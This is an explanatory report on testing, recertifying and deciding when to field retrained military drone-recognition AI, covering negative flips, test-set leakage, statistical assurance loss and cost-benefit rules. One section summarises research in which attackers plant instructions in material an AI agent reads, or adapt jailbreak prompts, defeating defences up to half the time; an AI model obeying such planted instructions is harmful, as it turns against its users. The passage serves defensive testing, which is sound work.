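The term "negative flip" comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) and means a case that the old version of a model gets right and the new version gets wrong. The researchers trained the same type of image classifier twice on the same photographs. Both versions got about 30% of the test images wrong, but 6.44% of all test images were negative flips from the first version to the second.

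Penalising the new model during training for departing from the old model's outputs reduced the flips. The best setting made the penalty six times as heavy on examples the old model had got right. It cut flips to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks, for both the old version and the new, cut flips to 1.70% and made the models more accurate. But averaging takes about 16 times as much computing, which may be too much for a small computer at a military post.

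Both methods helped much less when an update added new categories. Yan and colleagues doubled the number of categories from 500 to 1,000 and found flips on 8.05% of images from the original 500 categories. The penalty reduced this to about 7.1%, and averaging to 6.7%. The post's update also adds something new, although one airframe is a far smaller addition than 500 categories. Starting from the old model's weights did not prevent flips either, so the post can't assume that fine-tuning is safe.

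Engineers can also keep the old model running alongside the new one and choose between their answers case by case, one of several approaches listed in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026). Another approach is to blend the two models' weights, as proposed in 2024 and described in *RAGFlip* (2026).

A team could easily choose between the old and new models case by case if a signal showed which answers had flipped. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for such a signal in language models answering multiple-choice, mathematics and programming questions. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple choice and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, measures of how far the two versions' outputs had diverged helped more often. No signal was best for every update,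 and the questions whose answers flipped were not simply those that were hard for the old model. A team that wants to send risky cases back to the old model would have to use its own recordings to find out which signal identifies them.

Flip rates from different studies also need to be compared with care, because studies calculate them differently. Sheng and Lu divide the number of flips by the number of cases the old model got right, while Yan and colleagues divide by all cases. In the 1,000-recording example, the first method gives 3.3% and the second gives 3.0%.

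### Reusing old evidence on a new model

Replaying stored recordings is the fastest way to compare two models, but its value depends on what the force stored. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that find and click items on a computer screen. Before clicking, an agent follows a stored procedure for choosing where to zoom in. When the model changes, someone has to decide whether each procedure still helps. A full new test takes two to four requests to the model per task. Showing the new model the zoomed-in views that the old model chose takes only one request per task.

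When averaged over procedures, replay's results were close to the full test's on tasks where the new model's click on the old model's views matched its click without zooming and was near the old model's click. These made up 71% to 89% of tasks. Replay underestimated the new model mainly on the 4% to 18% of tasks where none of the old model's views contained the target, because the new model could not find a target that the old one had cropped out.

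The post would have the same problem if its computer saved only the video clips that the old model marked as interesting. It should save a sample of complete recordings from every sensor.

Decisions based on replay alone turned out at least as well as those from methods that added a limited number of fresh tests for each procedure. This result provides little evidence about dangerous updates, where a force most needs recertification, because no procedure in the study clearly went from helpful to harmful, or the reverse, when the model changed. The study also covered only three models, all from one company.

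### Recordings, simulation, ranges and combat

| Method | Speed | Cost | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Hours | Low, once people have labelled the recordings | Which known cases the update improves or worsens | How the crew and opponent will react, and anything nobody recorded |
| Simulation | Hours to run, months or years to build | Low per run, high to build and check | How the system copes with large raids and dangerous or rare combinations | Whether real sensors and people behave like the simulated ones |
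| Range trials | Days to weeks | High, because they need aircraft, staff and airspace | Whether the sensors, model, guns and crew work together | Rare failures, because flights are few |
| Limited combat use | Days to weeks for useful results | Low for the testers, possibly very high for the people at risk | How the model performs against the current opponent | Any drone that nobody notices or confirms |

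The team should use recordings to eliminate bad candidates, simulation to find combinations worth testing in flight, and its few flights to check what the other two can't. Combat use gives the most realistic evidence, but the force gets it only after accepting some of the risk that testing was supposed to reduce.

Simulation can mislead even when the software performs very well in it. DARPA developed an AI pilot that easily beat a human in a simulated dogfight, but the simulation did not test whether a person on board would tolerate its manoeuvres. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports that the agency then put the AI in a real aircraft with a safety pilot. According to Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, many of the manoeuvres that had excited people in simulation led the test pilots to switch the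 AI off.

A trustworthy simulator also takes a long time to build. The Pentagon abandoned its first attempt at a detailed combat simulator for the F-35 fighter and started again. Schmidt and Guertin consider the second version a gold standard, but it came into use only after manufacturers had built more than 1,000 aircraft. The problems testers then found cost more to fix than they would have earlier. The post can't build and check a simulator in seven days, so it has to use one already checked against real flights.

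For artificial images, the Department of Defense recommends a quicker check called principal component analysis, which identifies the main ways the images in a collection differ. For example, if real drone footage varies mostly with distance and light but the artificial footage varies mostly with the background, the program that generated the artificial footage has probably left something out. Failing this check is a good reason not to use the images, although they can pass it and still be unrealistic.

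Testers can learn more from a limited number of flights if they use substitutes. The Department of Defense describes surrogate aircraft that range from a foam hobby plane to a converted F-16. The post could put wings of the new shape on an inexpensive drone and add metal to imitate the radar return. Testers can also fly one real drone towards the post while the crew's screens show 30 simulated ones. That single flight tests how the crew handles a raid of 31, but it tests the guns and camera against only one real target.

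### Keeping a test set independent and up to date

Developers can spoil a test set by using it to choose between models, even if they never train on it or intend to cheat. Suppose they build 20 candidate models, each right 90% of the time, and try them all on the same 200 recordings. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 94% on average, through luck alone. The developers pick that one and report an improvement that doesn't exist. The effect is weaker when the models make similar errors, but a fresh set of recordings is the only sure way to remove it.

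The Department of Defense says it is common to set aside 10% to 30% of the data before training. Testers can then divide that portion into one set for the developers and one or more for outside evaluators. The post could withhold every recording from one raid in five, with someone outside the development team choosing the raids at random. Keeping each raid's recordings together prevents near-identical frames from appearing in both the training and test data. The evaluators should tell developers which types the model fails on without showing them the recordings.

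Testing is harder with a new threat because there are few recordings of it. If the post has only 100 recordings of a new drone, setting aside 20% gives testers 20. A model that misses 10% of these drones would still have a 12% chance of detecting all 20. Setting aside more recordings makes the test stronger but leaves fewer for training, so the team may do better to record more flights using copies of the drone.

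Even a test set that no developer has seen goes out of date. Suppose 90% of the recordings are more than six months old, and the model misses 3% of the drones in those and 15% in the newer recordings. Its overall miss rate is 4.2%, so it passes a 5% limit, but for a crew facing only recent drones the miss rate is three times that limit.

The team can avoid this by dating every recording and reporting results on recent recordings separately. After using a set of recordings for several decisions, it can release them for training and replace them with new ones. It should also keep a small permanent set of old threats, so it can compare this year's model with last year's and notice if a weakness returns.

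CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a presentation from the Pentagon's AI office, warns teams that their first split between training and test data will almost certainly be wrong, and advises them to save some data for later. For the post, that means keeping a few raids out of both sets at first.

Someone also has to maintain these sets and run the tests near the front. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, expects wartime updates within hours or days and doubts that every one can go back to a central test facility. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, he suggests training and certifying AI testers within individual units. This would save time, and it may become more necessary now that the Pentagon has cut its independent test office. But a tester whose unit is under attack has a strong reason to want the update to pass. It would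 be sensible for the unit to run the tests and for someone outside it to choose the recordings and set the limits.

### Testers who react to the updated model

Testing a model against a fixed list of enemy tactics shows how well it handles tactics the testers have already thought of. In Afghanistan, testing mine rollers against ordinary pressure-plate bombs would not have shown whether the rollers worked against the insurgents' next design.

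Research on attacks against AI software shows that defences can do well against a fixed list of attacks and still fail often against attackers who adapt. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), attackers planted instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Some defences rarely failed against fixed attacks but failed up to 50% of the time once attackers could see the results and revise their attempts. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports a similar result for prompts meant to make a chatbot break its rules. A guard that stopped nearly every fixed attack failed about one time in three against attackers who adapted.

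These attackers could revise their text and retry almost immediately, whereas a military opponent has to modify a drone and risk losing it. The gap for a drone recogniser may therefore be smaller or take longer to appear, but testing against a fixed list will still overstate how well the model performs.

The attackers in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) offer a useful pattern for a short exercise. They knew what information each defence used and how it made decisions, but could not see the model's weights, and they had up to 10 rounds to improve an attack. The post could use its last 12 flights in a similar way:

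1. Freeze the updated model and choose testers who did not build it. Explain how it works, but don't give them the model itself.
2. Use two flights to repeat tactics that fooled the old model. This shows whether the opponent's existing tricks still work.
3. Run five rounds of two flights. In each round, the testers change something the opponent could change within about a week, such as paint, height, speed or direction of approach.
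4. After each flight, tell the testers only what an opponent could observe, such as whether the guns turned towards the drone.
5. Try the most damaging change on the old model too, using the recordings from the exercise. If both models fail, the weakness is no reason to prefer the old one.

Suppose the model detected nine of the ten drones in the earlier test of the new threat but only one of the four in the last two rounds. Four flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the crew now knows which approach to watch, and the team has reason to look for a simple fix. If the model had instead detected all four, the team would have learned that these testers didn't find a weakness in five rounds.

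Testers should start afresh with each new model, because a fix may move the weakness elsewhere. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows mathematically that if the number of possible attacks is unlimited and each defence can cover only a limited number, every defence leaves a gap, which can move as the defence improves. If the number of attacks is finite, the defender eventually covers them all, provided that each gets fixed at some point and no later change undoes a fix. Negative flips break that last condition. Any tactic that beats the model in an exercise should therefore go into the permanent set of old threats.

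### How a shortcut shows up in the field

The team won't have time for everything, so it should write down what it skipped and what trouble would look like:

| Shortcut | What the crew is likely to see later |
|---|---|
| Testing only the new threat | Misses rise when an older drone reappears, perhaps weeks after the update |
| Looking only at the average | Total losses stay steady while one type of drone gets through far more often |
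| Reusing recordings the developers have seen | Results are worse than the test predicted from the first night, across many types |
| Skipping friendly and civilian objects | Alarms follow friendly flight schedules, and the crew starts to ignore them |
| Relying on simulation | Performance drops in bad weather, under jamming or in other conditions that the simulator simplified |
| Skipping the trial with guns and crew | The model recognises the drone, but the warning arrives late or nobody acts on it |
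| Using a fixed list of tactics | The update works well at first, then gets worse as the opponent experiments |

Some of these failures have already happened. Schmidt and Guertin describe troops who learned only after receiving new equipment that a drone could not connect to a Navy ship, or that jamming made an AI guidance system fail. The drone and the guidance software could each have performed perfectly when tested alone in a laboratory.

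Several shortcuts can produce the same symptom, so the team should keep a copy of the fielded model and run it on recordings of each failure. If the copy recognises a drone that got through, the fault probably lies in the timing, the connection to the guns or the crew's response, and retraining won't help. If the copy misses the drone, the team should run the old model on the same recording. If the old model recognises the drone, the team has found a negative flip that its tests missed.

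## Calculating how much assurance an expedited update costs

After its shortened test, the air-defence post has a retrained model and far fewer test results than officials had when they certified the old one. Whoever approves the update will want to know how much weaker the evidence is. The team can report the *assurance loss*, the rise in the failure rate that it can no longer rule out after an update. The calculation is short, but the answer depends mostly on how far the old model's results still apply to the new one, which the tests don't measure.

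### What a clean run of trials supports

A trial is one test that the model can pass or fail, such as one pass by a test drone. If the model fails at an unknown rate p and the result of one trial doesn't affect the next, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, the chance of 299 trials without a failure would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 299 trials can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

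With n trials and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so 30 clean trials support "below 10%" and 3,000 support "below 0.1%". The model's actual failure rate may be much lower than the bound, but 30 clean trials can't distinguish a model that rarely fails from one that fails on nearly 10% of cases.

Even a good model can easily miss this standard. A model that fails 0.5% of the time, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. A test that allows one failure needs 473 trials to support the same claim. The team has to choose its test beforehand, because adding trials after a failure until the model passes invalidates the 95% figure.

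### Counting old evidence at a discount

Suppose officials certified the old version after 299 clean trials, and the team has time for 60 trials of the new version, all clean. The team can count 60 trials if it ignores the old results, or 359 if it counts them in full. The *evidence weight*, w, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much of the old version's test evidence the team counts for the new version.

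Statisticians call this method the power prior. *From priors to performance* (2026), a paper on borrowing data from earlier studies, traces it to Ibrahim and Chen in 2000. The method raises the probability of the old results to the power w. For 299 clean trials, that turns (1 − p)^299 into (1 − p)^(299w), the probability of 299w clean trials. With w = 0.5, the old test counts as 149.5 trials.

The calculation also needs a starting assumption about the failure rate. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before any testing, and has the same effect as one extra clean trial. The 95% bound is then

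1 − 0.05^(1/(E + 1)), where E = 299w + 60

The bound is about 4.8% with a weight of 0 and about 1.4% with a weight of 0.5. The old model's bound was about 1%, so the assurance loss is 3.8 percentage points with a weight of 0 and 0.4 with a weight of 0.5, although the new model passed the same tests in both cases. The team would need about 150 more clean trials to lower the bound from 4.8% to 1.4% by testing alone.

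The weight given to the old results can also differ from one claim to another. The old certification test contained no examples of the new airframe, so its results get zero weight for that drone, and the bound is 4.8% even if all 60 new trials used it. For birds or older drones, the old results may deserve considerable weight.

### What happens over several updates

When the opponent changes its drones again, the team has to discount its evidence a second time. If E is the number of effective trials before an update and m is the number of new clean trials, then

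E after the update = w × E before it + m

With w at 0.5 and m at 60, the total falls over four updates from 299 trials to about 210, 165, 142 and 131. The 95% bound rises from 1.0% to 1.4%, 1.8%, 2.1% and 2.2%. The total levels off at E = m/(1 − w), where the discount removes as many trials as the new test adds. Here that is 120 trials, for a bound of about 2.4%.

| Evidence weight | Bound after one update with 60 new trials | Trials the total settles at | Bound at that level | New trials per update needed to stay at 299 |
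|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 60 | 4.8% | 299 |
| 0.2 | 2.4% | 75 | 3.9% | 240 |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 120 | 2.4% | 150 |
| 0.8 | 1.0% | 300 | 1.0% | 60 |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 600 | 0.5% | 30 |

The size of the original test does not affect where the total settles. At a weight of 0.5, only about nine of the original 299 trials still count after five updates, which take 15 months against an opponent who changes every 90 days. A force that began with 3,000 clean trials would also reach 120, but it would take longer.

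A team can also lose assurance without noticing if it spends every new trial on the latest threat. The evidence about older drones then shrinks with each update, and no new trials replace it. At a weight of 0.5, three updates reduce 299 trials to 150, then 75, then 37, and the bound for the older drones rises to 7.5%. Each update still looks careful on its own because it passed 60 trials on the drone that everyone was worried about.

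### Why old recordings can't supply the weight

The team can run the new model on the recordings from the old test. If the model gets all 299 right, and no developer has used them to train or choose between models, the team has good evidence that the new model handles the old inputs. The team still doesn't know how closely those inputs resemble tonight's.

A replay result of 299 out of 299 deserves much more weight against an opponent still flying last year's mix of drones than against one whose fleet is 60% new. An update to a military model usually involves simultaneous changes to the software and the inputs, and the weight given to the replay has to allow for both.

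A change of inputs alone can make a good record misleading. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the Ariane V rocket, whose makers reused a navigation unit from Ariane IV because they wrongly believed that the new rocket would demand no more of the unit than the old one had.

Official rules offer little help in choosing a weight. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, accepts a record of past use only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. In effect, any change sets the weight to 0, which they consider too strict because small changes rarely ruin a system. Other guidelines allow evidence from before a change but don't specify how much it should count,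 as Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024) notes in the thesis *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*.

### Comparing the two versions

One justification comes from counting how often the two models disagree on recent inputs, as in the leakage test. The new model can fail only where the old model fails or where the two disagree, so its failure rate can't exceed the old model's failure rate plus their disagreement rate.

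At 400 objects a night, the post can make 1,200 comparisons in three nights. If the models never disagree, the 95% upper bound on their disagreement rate is about 0.25%. Adding the old model's 1% bound gives 1.25% for the new model. If they disagree on 24 objects, the disagreement bound rises to about 2.8% and the total to 3.8%. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the total holds with at least 90% confidence.

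This method replaces the weight for old object types, as long as the old model's 1% bound still holds for them. It can't help with the new airframe, because the old model often fails on it and the two models are supposed to disagree there.

### A formula for the weight

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived the weight that gives the best predictions on average when old and new failure rates differ by a known amount. For pass/fail trials it is

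w = 1/(1 + 2ND)

where N is the number of old trials and D measures the difference between the old rate p₀ and the new rate p₁:

D = p₀ ln(p₀/p₁) + (1 − p₀) ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁))

If the rates are the same, D is 0 and the weight is 1. Otherwise, the number of usable old trials cannot exceed 1/(2D), however many the force ran.

| Old and new failure rates | Weight for 299 old trials | Usable old trials | Most that any number of old trials could be worth |
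|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 0.5% | 1 | 299 | No limit |
| 0.5% and 1% | 0.52 | 155 | 323 |
| 0.5% and 2% | 0.17 | 51 | 61 |
| 0.5% and 5% | 0.05 | 14 | 14 |

The table makes it easier to challenge a proposed weight. For a model that used to fail 0.5% of the time, a weight of 0.5 allows for an update that doubles the failure rate, while a weight of 0.8 allows for a rise to only about 0.73%. If the team can't explain why the update would raise the failure rate so little, it should use a lower weight.

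The formula is circular because the team would have to know the new failure rate to calculate the weight. Reznik suggests estimating D from the spread among several earlier studies, and finds that an estimate within a factor of ten gives nearly the best predictions. For the post, the earlier studies would be its own past updates. But the team wants a limit that the failure rate is unlikely to exceed, and a weight that predicts well on average may not provide one. Reznik also checked the formula with old and new rates between 20% and 50%, so applying it to the small rates in this table is an extrapolation.

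Software can estimate the weight by comparing old results with new ones. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved that in a common family of statistical models, a weight learned this way falls to 0 as data accumulate if the old and new results differ at all. Even if they agree completely, the weight doesn't converge to 1. In any case, 60 clean trials after 299 clean trials contain very little information about whether the failure rate has risen from 0.5% to 1%.

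### How often changes make things worse

A programme's own record may be the most persuasive evidence for a weight. For each past update, the team would compare failure rates before and after, using enough trials to detect a real difference. The record has to cover every update, including those nobody complained about.

Such records grow slowly. At four updates a year, a programme takes five years to complete 20. Even if none of the 20 did any harm, the chance that an update does harm could still be as high as about 14%, which is the 95% upper bound given by the same formula that applies to clean trials.

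*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined repairs to four ordinary operating systems: Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a mature commercial system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users. Fixes for concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other, were wrong 39% of the time. Developers who had never worked on the relevant files made 27% of the incorrect fixes. A force that sends replacement engineers to update an unfamiliar model in a hurry should expect some similar errors.

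Some estimates are lower. The software researcher Capers Jones estimated that roughly 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and badly structured programs, as quoted in the blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011). In the more recent *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues studied cases in which fixing one regression, a feature that used to work and then stopped, caused another.

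These rates count how many repairs contained a mistake, not how much less reliable the whole program became, so none of them is an evidence weight. An incorrect repair might still leave the program better than before. Retraining also differs from editing code because it can alter answers throughout a model. A team with no record of its own could reasonably start by assuming that 15% to 25% of its updates do some harm, then revise that figure as results come in.

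### Assuming the worst that the evidence allows

A single weight discounts the old evidence by the same amount for every update, although most updates may do no harm and a few may do a great deal. *Conservative Bayesian inference* handles this variation more directly. An assessor states a few beliefs that they can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one". The method then gives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

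Littlewood and colleagues applied the method to replacement software. In one example, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 uses and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any trials, the worst-case average failure rate of the new system is 11%, because the assessor hasn't ruled out that it fails every time. Ten clean trials reduce this to 0.5%, since a system that bad would almost certainly have failed by then, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%. More testing never brings it below 0.1%, because the assessor didn't claim that the old system was any better than that.

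The post can do the same calculation with their formula. Suppose its assessor is 95% sure that the old model fails less than 1% of the time, and 80% sure that the retrained one is no worse. The worst-case average failure rate is 26% before any trials, 2.0% after ten clean trials and 1.2% after 60. These figures average over everything the assessor considers possible, so they can't be compared directly with the 95% bounds above, but they show that the first few trials are especially useful for ruling out a disastrous update.

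A weight of 1 can be too optimistic even for an assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse. Using this weight means assuming that the new version's possible failure rates are exactly those of the old one. But a version that is no worse may be only slightly better than a bad predecessor, just good enough to survive the tests. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, the worst-case average after 10,000 clean trials is 1.38 failures per 10,000 uses, compared with about 0.83 from the ordinary calculation.

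Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, derived a formula for the confidence that a new version meets its limit. It applies when the old version has run without failure for so long that more running would add nothing:

confidence = φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n]

Here φ is the chance that the change did no harm, p is the required limit, ε is the better failure rate the engineers were aiming for, and n is the number of clean trials of the new version. In the worst case, the new version either meets the engineers' target or has a failure rate just above the limit. Before any new trials, the confidence is φ. Each clean trial then makes it slightly more likely that the new version meets the target.

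Suppose the limit is 1%, the target is 0.1%, and the share of harmful updates matches one of the published rates for faulty fixes:

| Share of updates that do harm | Confidence after 60 clean trials | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 96% | 40 |
| 14.8% | 91% | 132 |
| 24.4% | 84% | 201 |
| 39% | 73% | 276 |

Sixty trials are enough only in the first row. All four rows require fewer than the 299 trials needed for a model with no history, so old evidence helps, but it helps least where updates often go wrong. The table also assumes a more extensive record for the old model than it would have in practice.

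A less cautious method gives higher confidence from similar beliefs. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the old evidence applies in full and a 20% chance that it is worthless, leaving every failure rate equally likely. After 299 old and 60 new clean trials, this method gives 97% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Starting from the same 80%, the conservative formula gives 87%, even with an unlimited old record. The difference comes from what each method assumes about a bad update. If every rate is equally likely, a bad update usually has a high failure rate, so 60 clean trials make one very unlikely. But a short test is more likely to miss a bad update whose failure rate is only slightly above 1%. A model that fails 1.5% of the time, for example, has a 40% chance of passing all 60 trials.

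The formula requires φ to hold no matter how good the old version was. This is a reasonable assumption for missed drones when engineers only add a second detector. It is harder to defend for retraining, because a model that made very few mistakes has more room to get worse.

Without that assumption, more old evidence can reduce confidence in the new version. In a self-driving car example from Salako and colleagues, confidence peaked when the old version had completed roughly 500 million runs without failure, then fell. The assessor had said only that the new version was probably no worse, so as the old version came to look almost perfect, it became more plausible that the new one was worse.

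### Where the calculation fails

**Trials are rarely independent.** If the team gets its 60 trials by flying ten sorties with six passes each, the six passes in a sortie share the same weather, pilot and drone. If they always succeed or fail together, the team has only ten independent trials and a 95% bound of 24%. If the correlation between passes in the same sortie is 0.5, a common rule of thumb divides 60 by 1 + 5 × 0.5, which gives about 17 trials and a bound of about 15%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) points to earlier results in which small departures from independence had a significant impact. Sixty sorties with one pass each would be much better evidence than ten with six, if the post could fly that many.

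**The opponent chooses the inputs.** A 95% bound applies to the mix of inputs in the test, and in the 20-type example the opponent could raise the failure rate ninefold just by changing the mix the system faces in use. If the team spreads 60 clean trials over 20 types, each type gets three, and the bound for any single type is 53%. To claim a failure rate below 5% for every one of the 20 types, with a 5% chance that any of those claims is wrong, the team would need 117 clean trials of each type, or 2,340 in total.

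A test that allows for some failures needs even more examples. Priye and colleagues calculated how many examples a team needs for an 80% chance of showing that a model's error rate is below 10%, when the true rate is 5%. Testing one group of inputs takes 179 examples, and testing 50 groups takes 450 for each group. If the true rate is 9%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407. Improving a model that only just meets its limit is therefore often quicker than proving that it does.

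Reznik's formula assumes that the current failure rate stays the same while the team collects its data. If that rate changes, the team should discount recent results too, giving the least weight to the oldest. Sixty clean trials from the start of a month may count as fewer than 60 by the end if the opponent has started flying something else.

**Logs can be too coarse.** Field records may show only that the model was wrong on a certain night, not whether it missed a drone or raised a false alarm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found that, for self-driving cars, records without the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. The post should record the type of every failure from the first day, since it may be impossible to reconstruct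 later.

**Testing for rare, severe failures takes too many trials.** The post is allowed to mistake no more than one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a drone. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials without an error, and the shortened test had only six flights for friendly and civilian objects. A limit of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials. Even if each of the 400 objects the post tracks each night counted as a trial, that would take more than two years. An opponent who changes every 90 days would change eight times in that period.

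Engineers faced the same difficulty with civil aircraft in the 1990s. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports the conclusion that substantial confidence in such low failure rates has to come partly from evidence other than observed safe operation. For the post, one such source is the design of the whole system. Suppose the model mistakes at most one friendly aircraft in 100 for a drone, and the operator wrongly confirms at most one in 100 of those mistakes. If the two kinds of error are independent, the guns fire on at most one friendly aircraft in 10,000. The team can support each one-in-100 limit with 299 error-free trials, while testing the combined system would take about 30,000. Independence is a large assumption, though, because fog that causes the model to make a mistake can also mislead the operator, who is looking at the same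 camera picture.

For software simple enough to contain no faults, an assessor can also remove the floor on the worst-case failure rate by defending some confidence that the old version was perfect. In calculations by Littlewood and colleagues, adding a 95% chance of perfection to the earlier example reduces the worst-case average after 1,000 clean trials from 0.104% to about 0.006%. This could apply to the post's firing controls, but not to its recogniser, which is known to make mistakes.

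### No public measurements of assurance loss

There appear to be no public data on how much assurance a military AI system loses with each update. Kapusta and colleagues call it essential to revalidate a fielded system periodically or after particular events, but they don't quantify the assurance lost. Other industries haven't produced such figures either. In 2020, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had quantified their confidence that a replacement system was no worse than the old one, although engineers often argue this informally.

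A force could collect the data itself by running the full test on each update after release and comparing the result with the shortened test's prediction. Even 20 such comparisons would be a better basis for choosing a weight than rates borrowed from operating systems. Until those comparisons are available, the team should show the approving official both the bound with a weight of 0 and the bound it believes, and explain what justifies the difference.

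## Weighing early fielding against further delay

The official who has to approve the retrained model now has the results of the shortened tests and an estimate of the assurance loss. Testers could finish the full set of tests in another 14 days, but the old model would keep missing the new drones until then. Whether to wait depends on how much harm the delay would cause and what the remaining tests would probably find.

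### The decision rule

The force should field the update now if

daily benefit × days saved > chance of a defect that testing would have caught × harm the defect would do

Suppose the update stops three more attacks a day than the old model does. Waiting 14 days then lets 42 more attacks through. If there is a 5% chance that the update has a defect the remaining tests would have caught, fielding it early does less expected harm only if the defect would do less harm than 42/0.05 = 840 attacks getting through.

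The 5% is lower than the chance that the update has a defect of any kind, because waiting only helps with defects that the remaining tests would catch. For example, if a team believes that 20% of its updates do some harm, and that another 14 days of testing would catch one in four of the harmful ones, then the chance that waiting would catch a harmful update is 20% times one quarter, or 5%.

The harm depends on how long the defect stays in service. If it lets ten more attacks through each day and the crew goes back to the old model after five days, the total is 50 attacks. It would take 84 days to reach 840. A defect that the crew can notice and reverse is therefore a much weaker reason to wait than one that could shoot down an airliner on the first night. (A defective update may also fail to deliver its benefit. Allowing for that lowers the break-even figure from 840 to 798.)

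The days saved count only while the opponent is still flying the drone the update was built for. In the earlier timetable, the update reaches the post on day 16 with shortened testing and on day 30 with full testing. If the opponent changes its drones again on day 21, early fielding gains five useful days instead of 14, and the break-even harm falls to 300 attacks.

### Which number matters most

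| Daily benefit | Days saved | Chance of such a defect | Break-even harm, in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 5% | 840 |
| 1 | 14 | 5% | 280 |
| 6 | 14 | 5% | 1,680 |
| 3 | 7 | 5% | 420 |
| 3 | 28 | 5% | 1,680 |
| 3 | 14 | 1% | 4,200 |
| 3 | 14 | 20% | 210 |

Doubling the daily benefit or the days saved doubles the break-even harm, and doubling the chance of a defect halves it. Because the break-even harm is equally sensitive to all three numbers, the most important is the one the team knows least about. The test schedule gives the days saved. The team can estimate the daily benefit by running both models on recordings of recent raids, which might narrow it to between two and four attacks. The chance of a defect is much harder to determine. A team with little history could justify any figure from 1% to 20%, and the break-even harm is 20 times higher at 1% than at 20%.

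The harm may be even less certain, ranging from a few dozen attacks to thousands. The team can narrow that range by estimating how much harm the worst plausible defect would do in one night and how many nights would pass before the crew noticed.

The rule also treats a 5% chance of losing 840 attacks as equal to the certain loss of 42, but a force might recover from 42 and not from 840. This matters most when every post gets the update at once, as happened in 2024 when a faulty CrowdStrike security update crashed its customers' computers around the world. A force that could not absorb the larger loss should require a margin before fielding early, such as an expected benefit at least twice the expected harm.

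### Waiting for some of the tests

The official could field the update after only part of the 14 days of testing. Suppose a defect would do as much harm as 600 attacks. The first four days would catch most of the likely defects, reducing the chance of an undetected defect from 5% to 1%, and the other ten days would catch the rest.

| Choice | Attacks let through while waiting | Expected harm from defects | Total |
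|---|---|---|---|
| Field now | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Test for 4 days | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Test for 14 days | 42 | 0 | 42 |

Testing for four days is better than either fielding now or running every test, though the rule would favour fielding now if those were the only two options. The team should therefore apply the rule to each test in turn, starting with the ones that prevent the most harm per day of testing, and stop when the delay from the next test would cause more harm than the test is likely to prevent.

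Starting tests earlier also reduces the harm from waiting. If testers can do seven of the 14 days' work while engineers are still preparing the update, the finished update waits only seven more days for full testing. In that time 21 attacks get through, instead of 42 over 14 days. In December 2025 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, recommended involving testers sooner and testing in repeated short rounds. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

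### Harm to troops and harm to civilians

Using attacks as the unit on both sides of the rule works when delay and defects cause the same kind of harm, but not when delay endangers the crew and a defect endangers people in a passing aircraft.

Suppose one in ten of the attacks that get through kills a soldier, so that waiting 14 days leads to about four soldiers' deaths. Suppose also that fielding the update now adds a 2% chance that the guns shoot down an aircraft with 100 civilians on board, an expected loss of two lives. If every death counts the same, the force should field the update. If officials give three times as much weight to a civilian killed by their own guns, the two expected civilian deaths count as six, and they should wait.

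No test can show whether three is the right weight. The update protects the people at the base, but it puts passengers at risk who may gain nothing from it and who haven't accepted danger as part of their job, as soldiers have. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but it doesn't set a ratio for weighing harm to civilians against harm to soldiers.

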